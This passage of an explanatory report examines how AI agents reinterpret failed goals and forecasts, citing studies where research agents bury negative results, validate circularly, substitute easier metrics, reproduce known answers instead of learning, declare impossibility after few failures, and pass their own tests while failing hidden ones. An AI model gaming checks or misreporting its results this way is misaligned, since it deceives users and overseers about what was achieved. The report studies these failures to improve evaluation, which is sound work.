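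Experts read transcripts and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. Four of these bear on the standard of success:

| Pattern | What the agent does | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Buried negative results | Exaggerates its findings and hides negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% |
| Circular validation | Tests its method in a way that all but guarantees success | 69.0% |
| Substituted metric | Picks a measure that does not reflect the research question | 68.1% |
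| Conclusion fixed in advance | Shapes the experiment or analysis to fit a predetermined result | 39.2% |

### True numbers, wrong standard

One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent compared two models for finding objects in images. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a usable model scores well above 0.5, the standard model scored 0.015 and the agent's improved version scored 0.150, so neither worked. The agent's paper reported a 9.8-fold improvement and argued that the relative comparison was the finding to trust. Like the search-page agent's 60% cut in query time, this figure is correct but doesn't measure what matters.

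A GLM-5.2 agent had to learn from noisy observations how a simplified model of the atmosphere behaves. Instead, it typed in the equations that had generated the observations, along with their usual constant, and achieved an error of exactly zero, compared with a best published error of 0.21. The task had an explicit score set in advance, but this didn't stop the agent from achieving that result without learning from the observations.

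Another DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent knew the published temperatures at which four related materials break down. It adjusted six parameters of a model until the model reproduced those temperatures to within about 0.1 °C, then reported the match as support for a mechanism it had discovered. An automated grader gave the agent's conclusion 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with the original study.

Cases where an agent substitutes a metric are harder to interpret. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent studied how small British firms adopt digital technology and measured the gaps between firms of different sizes. The judge faulted the agent for not measuring prediction error, as the original study had. But the task description didn't mention prediction error, so the agent had only failed to guess the standard, not abandoned it. If many of the 545 runs in this category are similar, the 68.1% figure is weak evidence that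 agents replace a standard they were given with an easier one.

The researchers found goal drift, in which an agent gradually strays from its original objective, in only 62 runs (7.8%). They note that most misaligned goals were wrong from the start. A user could therefore catch many of these goals by reading the agent's plan before it has any results to defend.

Perhaps the clearest example of a reinterpreted prediction falls outside all four patterns. A Qwen3.7-Max agent predicted a crossover between causes of battery wear, but one cause dominated throughout. The agent then reinterpreted the result as a transition between processes within that cause. The researchers classed this as tunnel vision.

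### What the percentages count

Each percentage is a share of the 800 runs. A model judge wrote one analysis of each run, and a run counts once toward a pattern if the judge treated the pattern as established, however many times it occurred. One exaggerated finding in a run of about 92 steps could be enough for the run to count, so the 78.1% is not the share of negative results that agents hid. It also excludes another 67 runs in which the judge raised the problem with reservations.

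GPT-5 mini buried negative results in 69% of its runs, the lowest share of any model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 88%, the highest. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall, but it buried negative results in 86% of its runs and decided on its conclusion in advance in 55%, more than any other model. GPT-5 mini decided in advance in only 19% of its runs, but it gave up early in 44%, which may have left it with fewer results to slant.

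The judge was Claude Opus 5, working as an agent that could open the files from each run and rerun some of the code. The researchers compared its labels with those of three experts on 50 runs. The two agreed on 92.1% of individual labels, but some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most patterns are absent from most runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

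$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's kappa was 0.75 for individual patterns, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68% of labels. Kappa was 0.83 when the judge only had to identify which of four broad root causes applied. When the same model read only the transcript, in a single call, kappa was 0.53 for individual patterns and 0.62 for root causes.

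The judge's kappa of 0.75 is good, and not far below the 0.85 that the experts reached among themselves after five rounds of refining the categories. But it covers all 45 patterns together, and the researchers published no separate figure for buried negative results, so the judge may be better or worse at spotting those than it is overall.

The judge's instructions also pushed it to find fault. They asked for 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, with fewer allowed for very limited runs. If an analysis failed an automatic quality check, the judge was told to find at least five more. The experts used the same rubric, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show whether the rubric was too harsh. However, the judge had to cite evidence for every problem and give credit for real strengths. The percentages are better evidence of which problems are widespread than of their exact rates.

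### The detector that supposedly could not exist

Agents can also make the standard harder to meet. One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent declared its hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated. Accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data, which had a stronger signal.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, describes a more serious case. The researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to review its work. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate compute credits.

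The question concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design and test a detector for these drops in accuracy. The detector had to use something specific to these models, such as their internal signals.

The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper on this negative result, arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the reviewing authors, Viet Nguyen, gave the paper the lowest of six possible scores. He called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap", but praised the paper's honesty and thorough account of its limitations.

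Judged by the test for honest revision, the paper seems honest about its experiments but unfair in its conclusion. The agent disclosed its failed attempts well. However, the researchers had written down the original goal before the work began, and the agent adopted its new claim only after its six detectors had failed. If one had worked, the agent would presumably have presented it and never raised the question of impossibility. Six failures can't show that such detectors are impossible, although one success would have shown that they are possible. A fair verdict would be that the agent did not meet the original goal and that these six approaches failed, but that others might still work.

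A subagent that reviewed the final draft gave the agent this criticism, pointing out that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish a general negative. Over ten rounds of review, none of which ended in a recommendation to accept, the agent refined and qualified its paper but never returned to the search for a detector.

The study's design may be partly to blame. It required a paper and gave the agent no option to abstain, so an agent that simply reported failure would have broken its instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this may have led to the negative-results paper. The requirement doesn't explain why the agent stopped searching so early or left 59% of its model budget unused. It is also unclear what the agent would have done if "I could not build one" had been an acceptable answer.

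The individual failures were probably real. Nguyen wrote that in his experience the signals the agent had tried don't work. The researchers gave the same question to GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses and also reported a negative finding.

The researchers found no significant reward hacking, which here means tricking reviewers into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. An agent that must submit something can make its task easier by claiming either a breakthrough or that none is possible, and reviewers are likely to be more suspicious of a claimed breakthrough.

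### Tests that agents write for themselves

A standard can also change without the agent or the user noticing. This happens often in programming, where an agent usually writes its own tests and stops when they pass.

FeatureArc, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has agents build 73 software features in a total of 263 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a description of the required behaviour, with acceptance criteria, and a list of the exact names and error messages to use. It then writes the code, tests it however it likes and decides when to stop. Hidden tests check whether the new behaviour is correct.

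Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests. The pass rate for all stages was 50.4%, so an agent's passing tests were almost no evidence that it had met the user's requirements. The table separates stages by whether the agent had passed the one before:

| Previous stage | Hidden tests passed, all stages | Hidden tests passed when the agent's own tests passed |
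|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In both rows, the success rate when the agent's own tests passed is less than two percentage points higher than the overall success rate. The 24.5% comes from 713 stages, so it isn't the result of a few unlucky runs.

The tests an agent writes for its own code are weak evidence that the code is correct, because the agent bases both on the same reading of the task. If a specification requires search results to be sorted newest first and the agent misreads this as oldest first, it will write code that sorts oldest first and a test that checks for that order, and the test will pass. The agent's report that all tests pass is true, but the standard for success has changed from the specification to the agent's misreading of it.

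Function names are a simple example. In 228 stages, the hidden tests failed to compile because of something the agent had done. In 61.4% of these, the agent's code didn't match the required interface, for instance because a function was missing. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in a specification the agent had received. The agent's own tests could easily pass despite this, because they can call a function by whatever name the agent gave it.

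More thorough testing helps only somewhat. When an agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. Wang and colleagues also identified 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent was not building on an earlier failure and its own tests covered every criterion and passed. The most common cause, in 54.4% of these stages, was faulty logic or a misread specification.

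The hidden tests might have been unfair, so one of the researchers examined a random sample of 60 such stages and found none that depended on information the agent lacked. In 34, a specification explicitly stated the requirement that the agent had missed. In 12, the requirement followed from the specifications, and in 14, from the existing code. The researcher had helped build the benchmark and may have been inclined to see its tests as fair, but the 34 explicit requirements left little room for interpretation.

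An agent that misreads a specification and tests its work against that misreading reports success by a different standard from the one the user first set. It isn't defending a failed prediction, and it may have written its tests before it saw any result. Tests by someone who has read the specification but not the agent's code would avoid copying the agent's mistake. A new instance of the same model could write them, though it might misread the same sentence in the same way.

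### When the question should change

Researchers often change their questions for good reasons, such as an early result showing that the original question rested on a mistake or that a different one matters more. Holding every agent to its first plan would also worsen a problem reported in both research studies, that agents change course too rarely. The detector agent kept refining a weak paper when it should have started again, and in 20.2% of the AutoResearchEval runs, agents persisted with an approach that had reached a dead end.

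Sometimes the original measure is bad. A Qwen3.7-Max agent simulated people and AI systems processing archives, and the result contradicted its hypothesis. The agent then objected that its measure favoured AI working alone simply because AI was 8.5 times faster, and it began a second simulation with a measure that included quality. The run ended before the agent had delivered anything, and the researchers classed the run as goal drift. The objection was still reasonable, even though the agent raised it only after an unwelcome result.

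An agent can also change its claim to a less favorable one. In the other project in the July 2026 study, an agent investigated how to control a language model's personality by altering its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The agent chose a fairer comparison by giving a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. The agent accepted this, and the final paper states that its approach was no better on equal terms.

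These are good arguments for letting agents change their goals, but a report should still state the original goal and whether the agent met it, then explain what the agent did instead and when and why it switched. For the detector, this might read: "I did not build a detector that meets the brief. I rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. I then studied why they failed, and the rest of this paper is about that." Readers may still find the second part valuable, but the new claim deserves less trust until someone tests it on fresh data, because the agent chose it after seeing results.

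Disclosure also has to appear where readers will see it. The most common pattern in AutoResearchEval, seen in 82.5% of runs, was that an agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and didn't correct it. In one run, an agent compared ways of forecasting the energy needed to heat and cool buildings, and a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had barely learned anything, with an R² of 0.076, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in the review section at the end of its paper, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure and would have misled anyone who read no further.

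*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* suggests that software could refuse such a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This would have caught the energy forecast, but not flaws that the agent never writes down. An agent trained under the rule might also learn to write down fewer flaws. A verdict on the original goal is harder to avoid, because the report must include one whether or not the agent has found a flaw.

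Someone other than the agent should judge whether the original goal was met, since models tend to judge work they have just produced leniently. Users also need to accept "not met" as a legitimate result, or agents will have a reason to find a goal that they did meet. The original goal must also be clear enough to judge. The detector's brief called for an alarm when accuracy was "materially worse" on new data but set no threshold.

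## Vague predictions and precise resolution criteria

Vague forecasts, like the detector's brief, leave someone to decide afterwards what counts as failure. A forecast can lose only if some possible result would prove it wrong, and a forecaster can avoid that by leaving any of four things open:

- the event ("the new index will help")
- the threshold ("the page will be much faster by Friday")
- the deadline ("the page will load in half the time")
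- the probability ("the page may load in half the time by Friday")

The forecast with "may" fits either outcome, even though it looks precise because it names a target and a day. Forecasting tournaments avoid these problems by writing resolution criteria, which are rules that use a named source and a deadline to settle whether a prediction came true. A resolver, either a person or a program, applies the rules once the outcome is known.

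### How people read "likely"

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, said about 65%. The official and his staff had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording. No attack came, and a member who had meant 80% could have claimed to have meant 20%.

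Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave odds for five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues laughed at the idea and others attacked it as bogus precision, and Kent gave up on a fixed vocabulary.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about such phrases. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. These are some of the analysts' results:

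| Phrase | Most common reading | Analysts within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Wark's respondents had more trouble with words for amounts, which matter for thresholds. When asked what number "considerable" stood for, 47% said it could not be measured. The most common reading of "many" was anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Respondents also disagreed about deadlines, with 19% taking "the next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four years, and 34% two to five years.

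Official definitions help only if readers see them. US intelligence guidelines now define "likely" as 55% to 80%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers meant. Without definitions, people's best estimates fell within the official range 59% of the time. A link to a table of definitions raised this only to 64%, and fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked it. When the range appeared in brackets after the word, the figure was 82%.

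Experts also disagree with one another. According to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Such low readings may be reasonable in a field where a 10% chance is alarmingly high, but a skier who doesn't know the convention could badly misread the warning.

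*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that individuals tend to use words such as "likely" fairly consistently, although usage differs between people and can be influenced by context. A forecaster could therefore usually say what they meant by "likely", but the answer is much more useful if they give it before the result is known. If the forecast includes both a word and a number, the number should probably come first. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which "unlikely (20% chance)" led readers towards outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range, while "20% chance (unlikely)" did not.

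### How models read "likely"

Language models assign slightly higher probabilities to most of these words than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5, on eleven expressions ranging from "impossible" to "certain". Each model converted each expression, shown without a surrounding sentence, to a number between 0 and 100 ten times. The researchers compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

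The models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which models read as about 51% and people as about 37%. (People hardly agree on this word either. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, report that they use it for anything from 17% to 89%.)

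For pairs of opposites, the researchers published the sum of the two average readings, which is enough to estimate the size of the inflation. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' averages add up to 95.7. The average inflation per word is therefore

$$\frac{95.7 - 85}{2} \approx 5.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The same calculation gives about 3.6 points for "probable" and "improbable", and 1.4 for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The inflation seemed about two points larger for negative words than for positive, but the evidence for this is borderline.

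A five-point gap is small compared with the disagreement among people. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". Petridis and colleagues also used only one wording for their instructions, and their human averages come from well before current models existed. A user who reads a model's "unlikely" as a person's "unlikely" will be slightly too confident that the event won't happen, but the interpretation depends more on which person is reading.

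A second test in the same study is more relevant to failed forecasts, because an agent that writes "likely" on Monday may have to turn the word back into a number on Friday. The researchers gave each model a random number and asked for a matching phrase, then showed it only the phrase in a separate query and asked for the number. On average, GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0. Four of the smaller models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. An agent would avoid this error by storing the original number.

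A model may also define a phrase sensibly but use it differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct and used the results to estimate the probability that best fitted each phrase. "Very likely" corresponded to 36%, compared with 85% in studies of people, and "almost certain" to 68%, compared with 92%. The exact values look unreliable, because "likely" came out at zero and three unrelated phrases had identical values, which suggests that the method had little data on some of them. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it was answering questions with known answers rather than making forecasts. Even so, the result is a reason not to interpret a model's forecasts by how it defines these phrases.

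### Forecasts without a required format

Many forecasting experiments dictate the answer format, so they can't show how often models would give unscorable forecasts if they were free to answer as they like. The prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) require an answer in the form "Forecast: X%". The basic prompt in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) allows only a number between 0 and 1.

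Studies of ordinary factual questions suggest that models often state no probability unless asked, and that their wording is a poor substitute for one. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short extracts. It was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) measured whether three small open models sounded more confident when they gave the same answer more consistently. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to 0.55–0.59.

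These studies cover existing facts, and a model might hedge more about the future. Researchers could test this by asking models open questions about future events and having two people independently list the outcomes that would make each forecast wrong. If the two lists differ, or either is empty, the forecast was too vague to score.

### Making the search-page prediction scorable

Monday's prediction was that the index "will make the search page much faster this week". The table below rewrites it one part at a time. The middle column, read from top to bottom, is the finished forecast.

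| Part | Wording | Argument it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The search page's median load time will fall | "The database query is faster" |
| Threshold | from 800 milliseconds to 600 or less, | "20 milliseconds is a lot over a million searches" |
| Source | as shown for all visitors on the company's monitoring dashboard, | "It was fast on my test machine" |
| Deadline | measured over the whole of this Friday, midnight to midnight UTC. | "It shipped early the following week" |
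| Probability | The chance of this is 80%. | "I only said it might" |
| Unforeseen cases | If the index is not live by then, the answer is no. If the dashboard is missing more than an hour of data, use the server logs. If those are missing too, annul the question. Heavy traffic is not a reason to annul. | "The launch slipped, so the forecast doesn't count" |

Under this version, the agent's forecast fails without any debate about the word "much". The index was not live on Friday, and even the 780 milliseconds measured later would have missed the target.

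The threshold of 600 is only an example, and the person who has to act on the result should choose the actual number. If the manager could do without new servers once the page loads in 600 milliseconds, 600 is the right threshold. An agent that sets its own threshold could pick 795 and be sure of success. The forecast should also give Friday's date, since someone may read it weeks later.

The agent might object that it meant to predict the effect of the index and had no control over the launch. It could make a separate, conditional forecast that if the index is live by Thursday night, the median on Friday will be 600 milliseconds or less. If the launch is delayed past then, the conditional forecast is void and only the original one counts. Unlike Tetlock's experts, the agent has to state its condition before it knows whether it will need it.

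### Writing and resolving questions automatically

Careful criteria take time to write, and someone then has to look up the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates both. Given a text such as a news article, one agent searches the web and proposes rough questions about what might happen next, and another makes them precise. Further agents then check whether each question is good, whether it is ambiguous and whether a program could resolve it. In autumn 2025, the system produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499 of the questions.

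The instructions for writing precise questions cover many of the parts in the search-page table. The agent must define every relevant term, down to what counts as a "meeting" between two presidents. It must give start and end dates, with a time zone. It must choose a source that is certain to exist by the deadline, which rules out a consultancy report that may never appear. The instructions do not require a rule for what to do if the source fails.

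In January 2026, three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 broke the ties. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no. It cancelled the remaining 5 because their criteria could not settle them fairly.

An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. The system had got 4 of them wrong. It gave the wrong answer to two, and it answered two of the three questions that the expert annulled. All three were annulled for lack of data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish what the question needed.

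From those three cases, the researchers estimate how many of the system's questions need annulling. Their method adds one imaginary annulled question and one imaginary sound one to the sample, so that a small sample never produces an estimate of exactly zero:

$$\frac{3 + 1}{100 + 2} \approx 3.9\%$$

Across all 1,499 questions, that would mean about 59 annulments instead of 5. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, but even 1.1% would mean about 16 annulments.

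The shortfall comes from the resolver. Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept snippets from search results without checking that they came from a source the question allowed, and it would have annulled nothing on its own. All five annulments came from Opus, which received only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, so the other 1,368 could not have been annulled. A resolver like this scores unanswerable questions as hits or misses, which puts invalid results in the forecaster's record.

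Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of them. Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system matches or exceeds the quality of human-written questions. "Matches" seems safer than "exceeds", because the plausible range for their own annulment rate reaches 8.4% and all their questions closed within three months, which left less time for sources to disappear than if the questions had run for years. The researchers also hired forecasters to review 149 of the system's questions before the results were known. The forecasters rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully.

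### Why some questions have no answer

A question can be perfectly clear and still be impossible to resolve. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, had eight models write smaller questions whose answers would help forecasters with a larger one. For example, a question about investment in data centres over the next six months might help to predict a recession. Each model wrote one for each of 293 larger questions. A separate agent that searched news articles could resolve between 86% and 95% of them, depending on the model. The researchers then sorted a sample of 50 failures by cause:

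| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data are unavailable | 50% | Live dashboards show a company's revenue for the day, but news sources keep no record of the daily figures |
| Nobody can observe the outcome reliably | 32% | Two magazine covers prove that at least two women appeared on *TIME*'s cover, but a "no" requires checking every issue |
| The timing is wrong | 18% | The event happens before the deadline, but the official figures come out after it |

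The researchers note that the large share of data problems is expected because the resolver relies on news. One with access to company records or official databases would presumably do better. Bosse and colleagues had similar trouble with agents that searched the whole web. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list under particular orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because a lack of news about additions does not show that there were none, so answering the question requires searching the list itself.

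For the search page, the easiest precaution is to check that the dashboard stores its data. If it shows only the past 24 hours, somebody needs to export Friday's figures on Saturday morning, or the question will fail the same way the daily revenue question did.

CruxBench also shows that small differences in wording can change how a question resolves. It compared questions that different models had written for the same larger question. When two questions were nearly identical in meaning and both contained a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time. Nearly identical questions resolved differently in 24% of cases.

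In one pair, the larger question was whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and formal charges followed four days later. A forecast with a deadline of 27 October would have succeeded under Claude's wording and failed under DeepSeek's. Either wording is fair if the forecaster commits to it in advance. A forecaster who had written only that police would "catch the thieves" could afterwards pick whichever wording made the forecast come true.

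### When exact criteria miss the point

Precise criteria can still measure the wrong thing. An agent could bring the search page's median time down to 600 milliseconds by speeding up easy searches while the slowest ones, where visitors give up, get even slower. It could also make the page show fewer results. Either way, it would meet the criteria and leave visitors worse off.

Automated question writing adds to this risk. Bosse and colleagues advise their question-writing agent to replace a broad event with a specific indicator. For a war between China and Taiwan, they suggest asking whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. That is much easier to check, but a war might start with a naval blockade and no missiles. They also tell the agent to put a question's quality above its faithfulness to the original idea, and encourage it to change thresholds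 until the outcome is uncertain. This makes sense for a benchmark, which needs questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones, but someone judging a plan needs the threshold that matters to them, even if the outcome is almost certain.

Some of Kent's colleagues would have said that many judgments are too loose to express as odds. Kent partly agreed. When analysts had no basis for an estimate, he wanted them to write that an event was "possible" and add nothing. Such a statement can be useful because it may prompt someone to prepare. But it shouldn't count as a correct forecast if the event happens, since it would have been equally true if the event hadn't happened.

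Asking several questions answers the objection better. For the search page, these could cover the median load time, the slowest 5% of loads and the share of searches that end in a click. No single trick is likely to improve all three. The agent and the manager must also agree beforehand on how to combine the answers, for instance by counting the plan as a success only if it meets all three targets. Otherwise the agent just has more measures to choose from.

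Smaller questions may also improve the forecast itself. For 500 of their questions, Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five related questions and research those first. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. This modest gain may be partly due to timing, because the research on the smaller questions took place two days later.

If the outcome that matters is an impression, the criteria can specify who will judge it. For example, the forecast could be that at least two of three named colleagues will call the page much faster after trying it both before and after the change. "Much" is still vague, but the colleagues, rather than the agent, decide what it means.

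### Resolvers and annulment

A resolver needs only the criteria and the evidence. Hiding the probability, who made the forecast and what the forecaster thinks went wrong removes an obvious source of bias. This matters most when the resolver is a model, since models judge their own recent output leniently. For the search page, a short program could compare Friday's median with 600 and print the answer. A person or a fresh copy of the model would have to resolve the prediction only if data were missing.

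A resolver with no stake in a prediction can still get the answer wrong. Bosse and colleagues' system wrote a question about whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road-safety grant programme on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The resolvers checked in January. Gemini 3 Pro opened the current page, saw a "last updated" date within the period and gave an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 replied under some instructions that nobody could verify the answer, but under others it found archived copies of the page from the relevant dates.

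Opus was right to object, because a page seen in January does not show what it listed in December. The question's author could have prevented the disagreement by naming an archived copy as the source. This disagreement was easy to settle because the two resolvers were programs and the archive provided the answer. If a forecaster's money or reputation had depended on the answer, the losing side would have had more reason to keep arguing.

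Using several copies of one model is only a partial safeguard. Bosse and colleagues gave two of their three Gemini agents the same instructions and the third different ones. The identical pair disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each of them disagreed with the third on 100 or more, so agreement between identical copies is weaker evidence than it looks. Having a person check every question would take about 325 hours, since the expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance. Having a person check every disputed question and a random sample of the rest would be more practical.

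Annulment needs particular care because a forecaster can use it to avoid having a wrong forecast counted. The original question should state the grounds for annulment, and whoever rules on them should not know which outcome would favor the forecaster.

The scoring should also not reward forecasters for writing questions that nobody can resolve. CruxBench (Dai et al.) gave such questions a score of zero instead of dropping them, so that models could not gain by being vague. A similar rule would suit agents that write their own predictions. A question that fails because the agent worded it badly or chose a source that never had the data should count against the agent, but one that fails because a government shutdown stopped the data should not. In both cases, the published record should keep the annulled forecast and the reason for annulling it, so that readers can see whether an agent tends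 to have forecasts annulled when they were about to prove wrong.

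## Writing down predictions and tests before the result

Precise criteria prevent an agent from reinterpreting a failed forecast as a success only if they were written before the result was known. An agent that has already seen the result can write an exact, checkable criterion that the result meets.

Suppose the search-page agent tracks ten measures, and the index does nothing for any of them. Each measure still has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one looks like a success is

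$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

With twenty independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a lucky success, the chance of at least one lucky success is 64%. Measures of the same page tend to move together, which lowers this chance, but the agent can also choose among days, groups of visitors and ways of averaging, which raises it. If the agent had named a single measure on Monday and kept to it, the chance would have stayed at 5%.

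Pre-registration means recording a prediction, its test and the planned analysis where nobody can alter them, before the result exists. Scientists adopted it to prevent p-hacking and HARKing. P-hacking is trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, which usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. HARKing, or "hypothesising after the results are known", is presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. Both are common. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 54% admitted to HARKing and 67% to selective reporting.

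### Whether it works in human science

If pre-registration prevents false successes, pre-registered predictions should succeed less often than others. In three early comparisons in psychology, they did. In one, the share of positive results was 44% with pre-registration and 96% without. But all three comparisons included registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan in advance and agrees to publish whatever the result. The review or the promise to publish could explain the gap.

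van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left registered reports out. They matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years, and found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in the pre-registered group. Those studies did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how large a sample they needed. This may hide some of the benefit, because a larger sample detects more real effects and so raises the share of positive results. Still, it is the best-matched comparison of the four, and it gives little support to the idea that registering a plan is enough to prevent p-hacking.

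Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a stricter registry that had better results, run at the University of Edinburgh for experiments on psychic ability. Its administrators review each plan for a study that tests a hypothesis and have asked for changes to almost all of them. They then post the plan publicly, and researchers can't withdraw it once testing has begun. Only 16 of 100 registered hypotheses were supported, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered studies from the same journals. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve real scrutiny. "Only" is too strong for one comparison in an unusual field, especially since more careful researchers may have chosen to register. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of fair tests should succeed by luck, so even the 16% suggests that registration left some problems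 unsolved.

### Undisclosed changes to the plan

Researchers often depart from their registered plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 psychology studies published with a pre-registration badge. Two followed their plans exactly and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one change that the researchers had not fully disclosed, most often to the analysis or the rules for excluding data.

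Some changes to a plan are trivial, as when one team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake, and said so. Other changes alter the question being studied, such as one described in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). The trial's registered main outcome was sharpness of vision after six months, but its published main outcome was the share of participants who became short-sighted within three years. The review combined checks of more than 6,000 studies, mostly clinical trials, and estimated that 29% to 37% had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Many of the checks didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so the share with an undisclosed discrepancy must be lower.

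A registered plan does little good if nobody reads it. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 pre-registered articles with public review histories, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration. Reminding reviewers may not be enough, since a trial that sent them information about the registration found no effect. *Discrepancy review* tried a more direct approach, in which one reviewer's job is to compare the manuscript with its registration. An AI agent's report needs a similar check against the plan registered before the result.

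### Why language models make it harder

Pre-registration normally works because the data don't exist when the researcher writes the plan. But once a company has released a language model, a researcher can try fifty prompts, find one that gives the desired answer, register that prompt, and then run the study as if the result were unknown.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much a researcher's choice of settings can change the result. She tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The results ranged from estimates that moved strongly towards the number to estimates that moved strongly away from it. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed with each other and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

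Some economists have argued that pre-registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes pre-registration more necessary by removing the main obstacle to searching for a favourable version. Her reply is persuasive. Publishing the code lets others rerun the version that worked, but they would get the same lucky result and learn nothing about the versions the researcher discarded.

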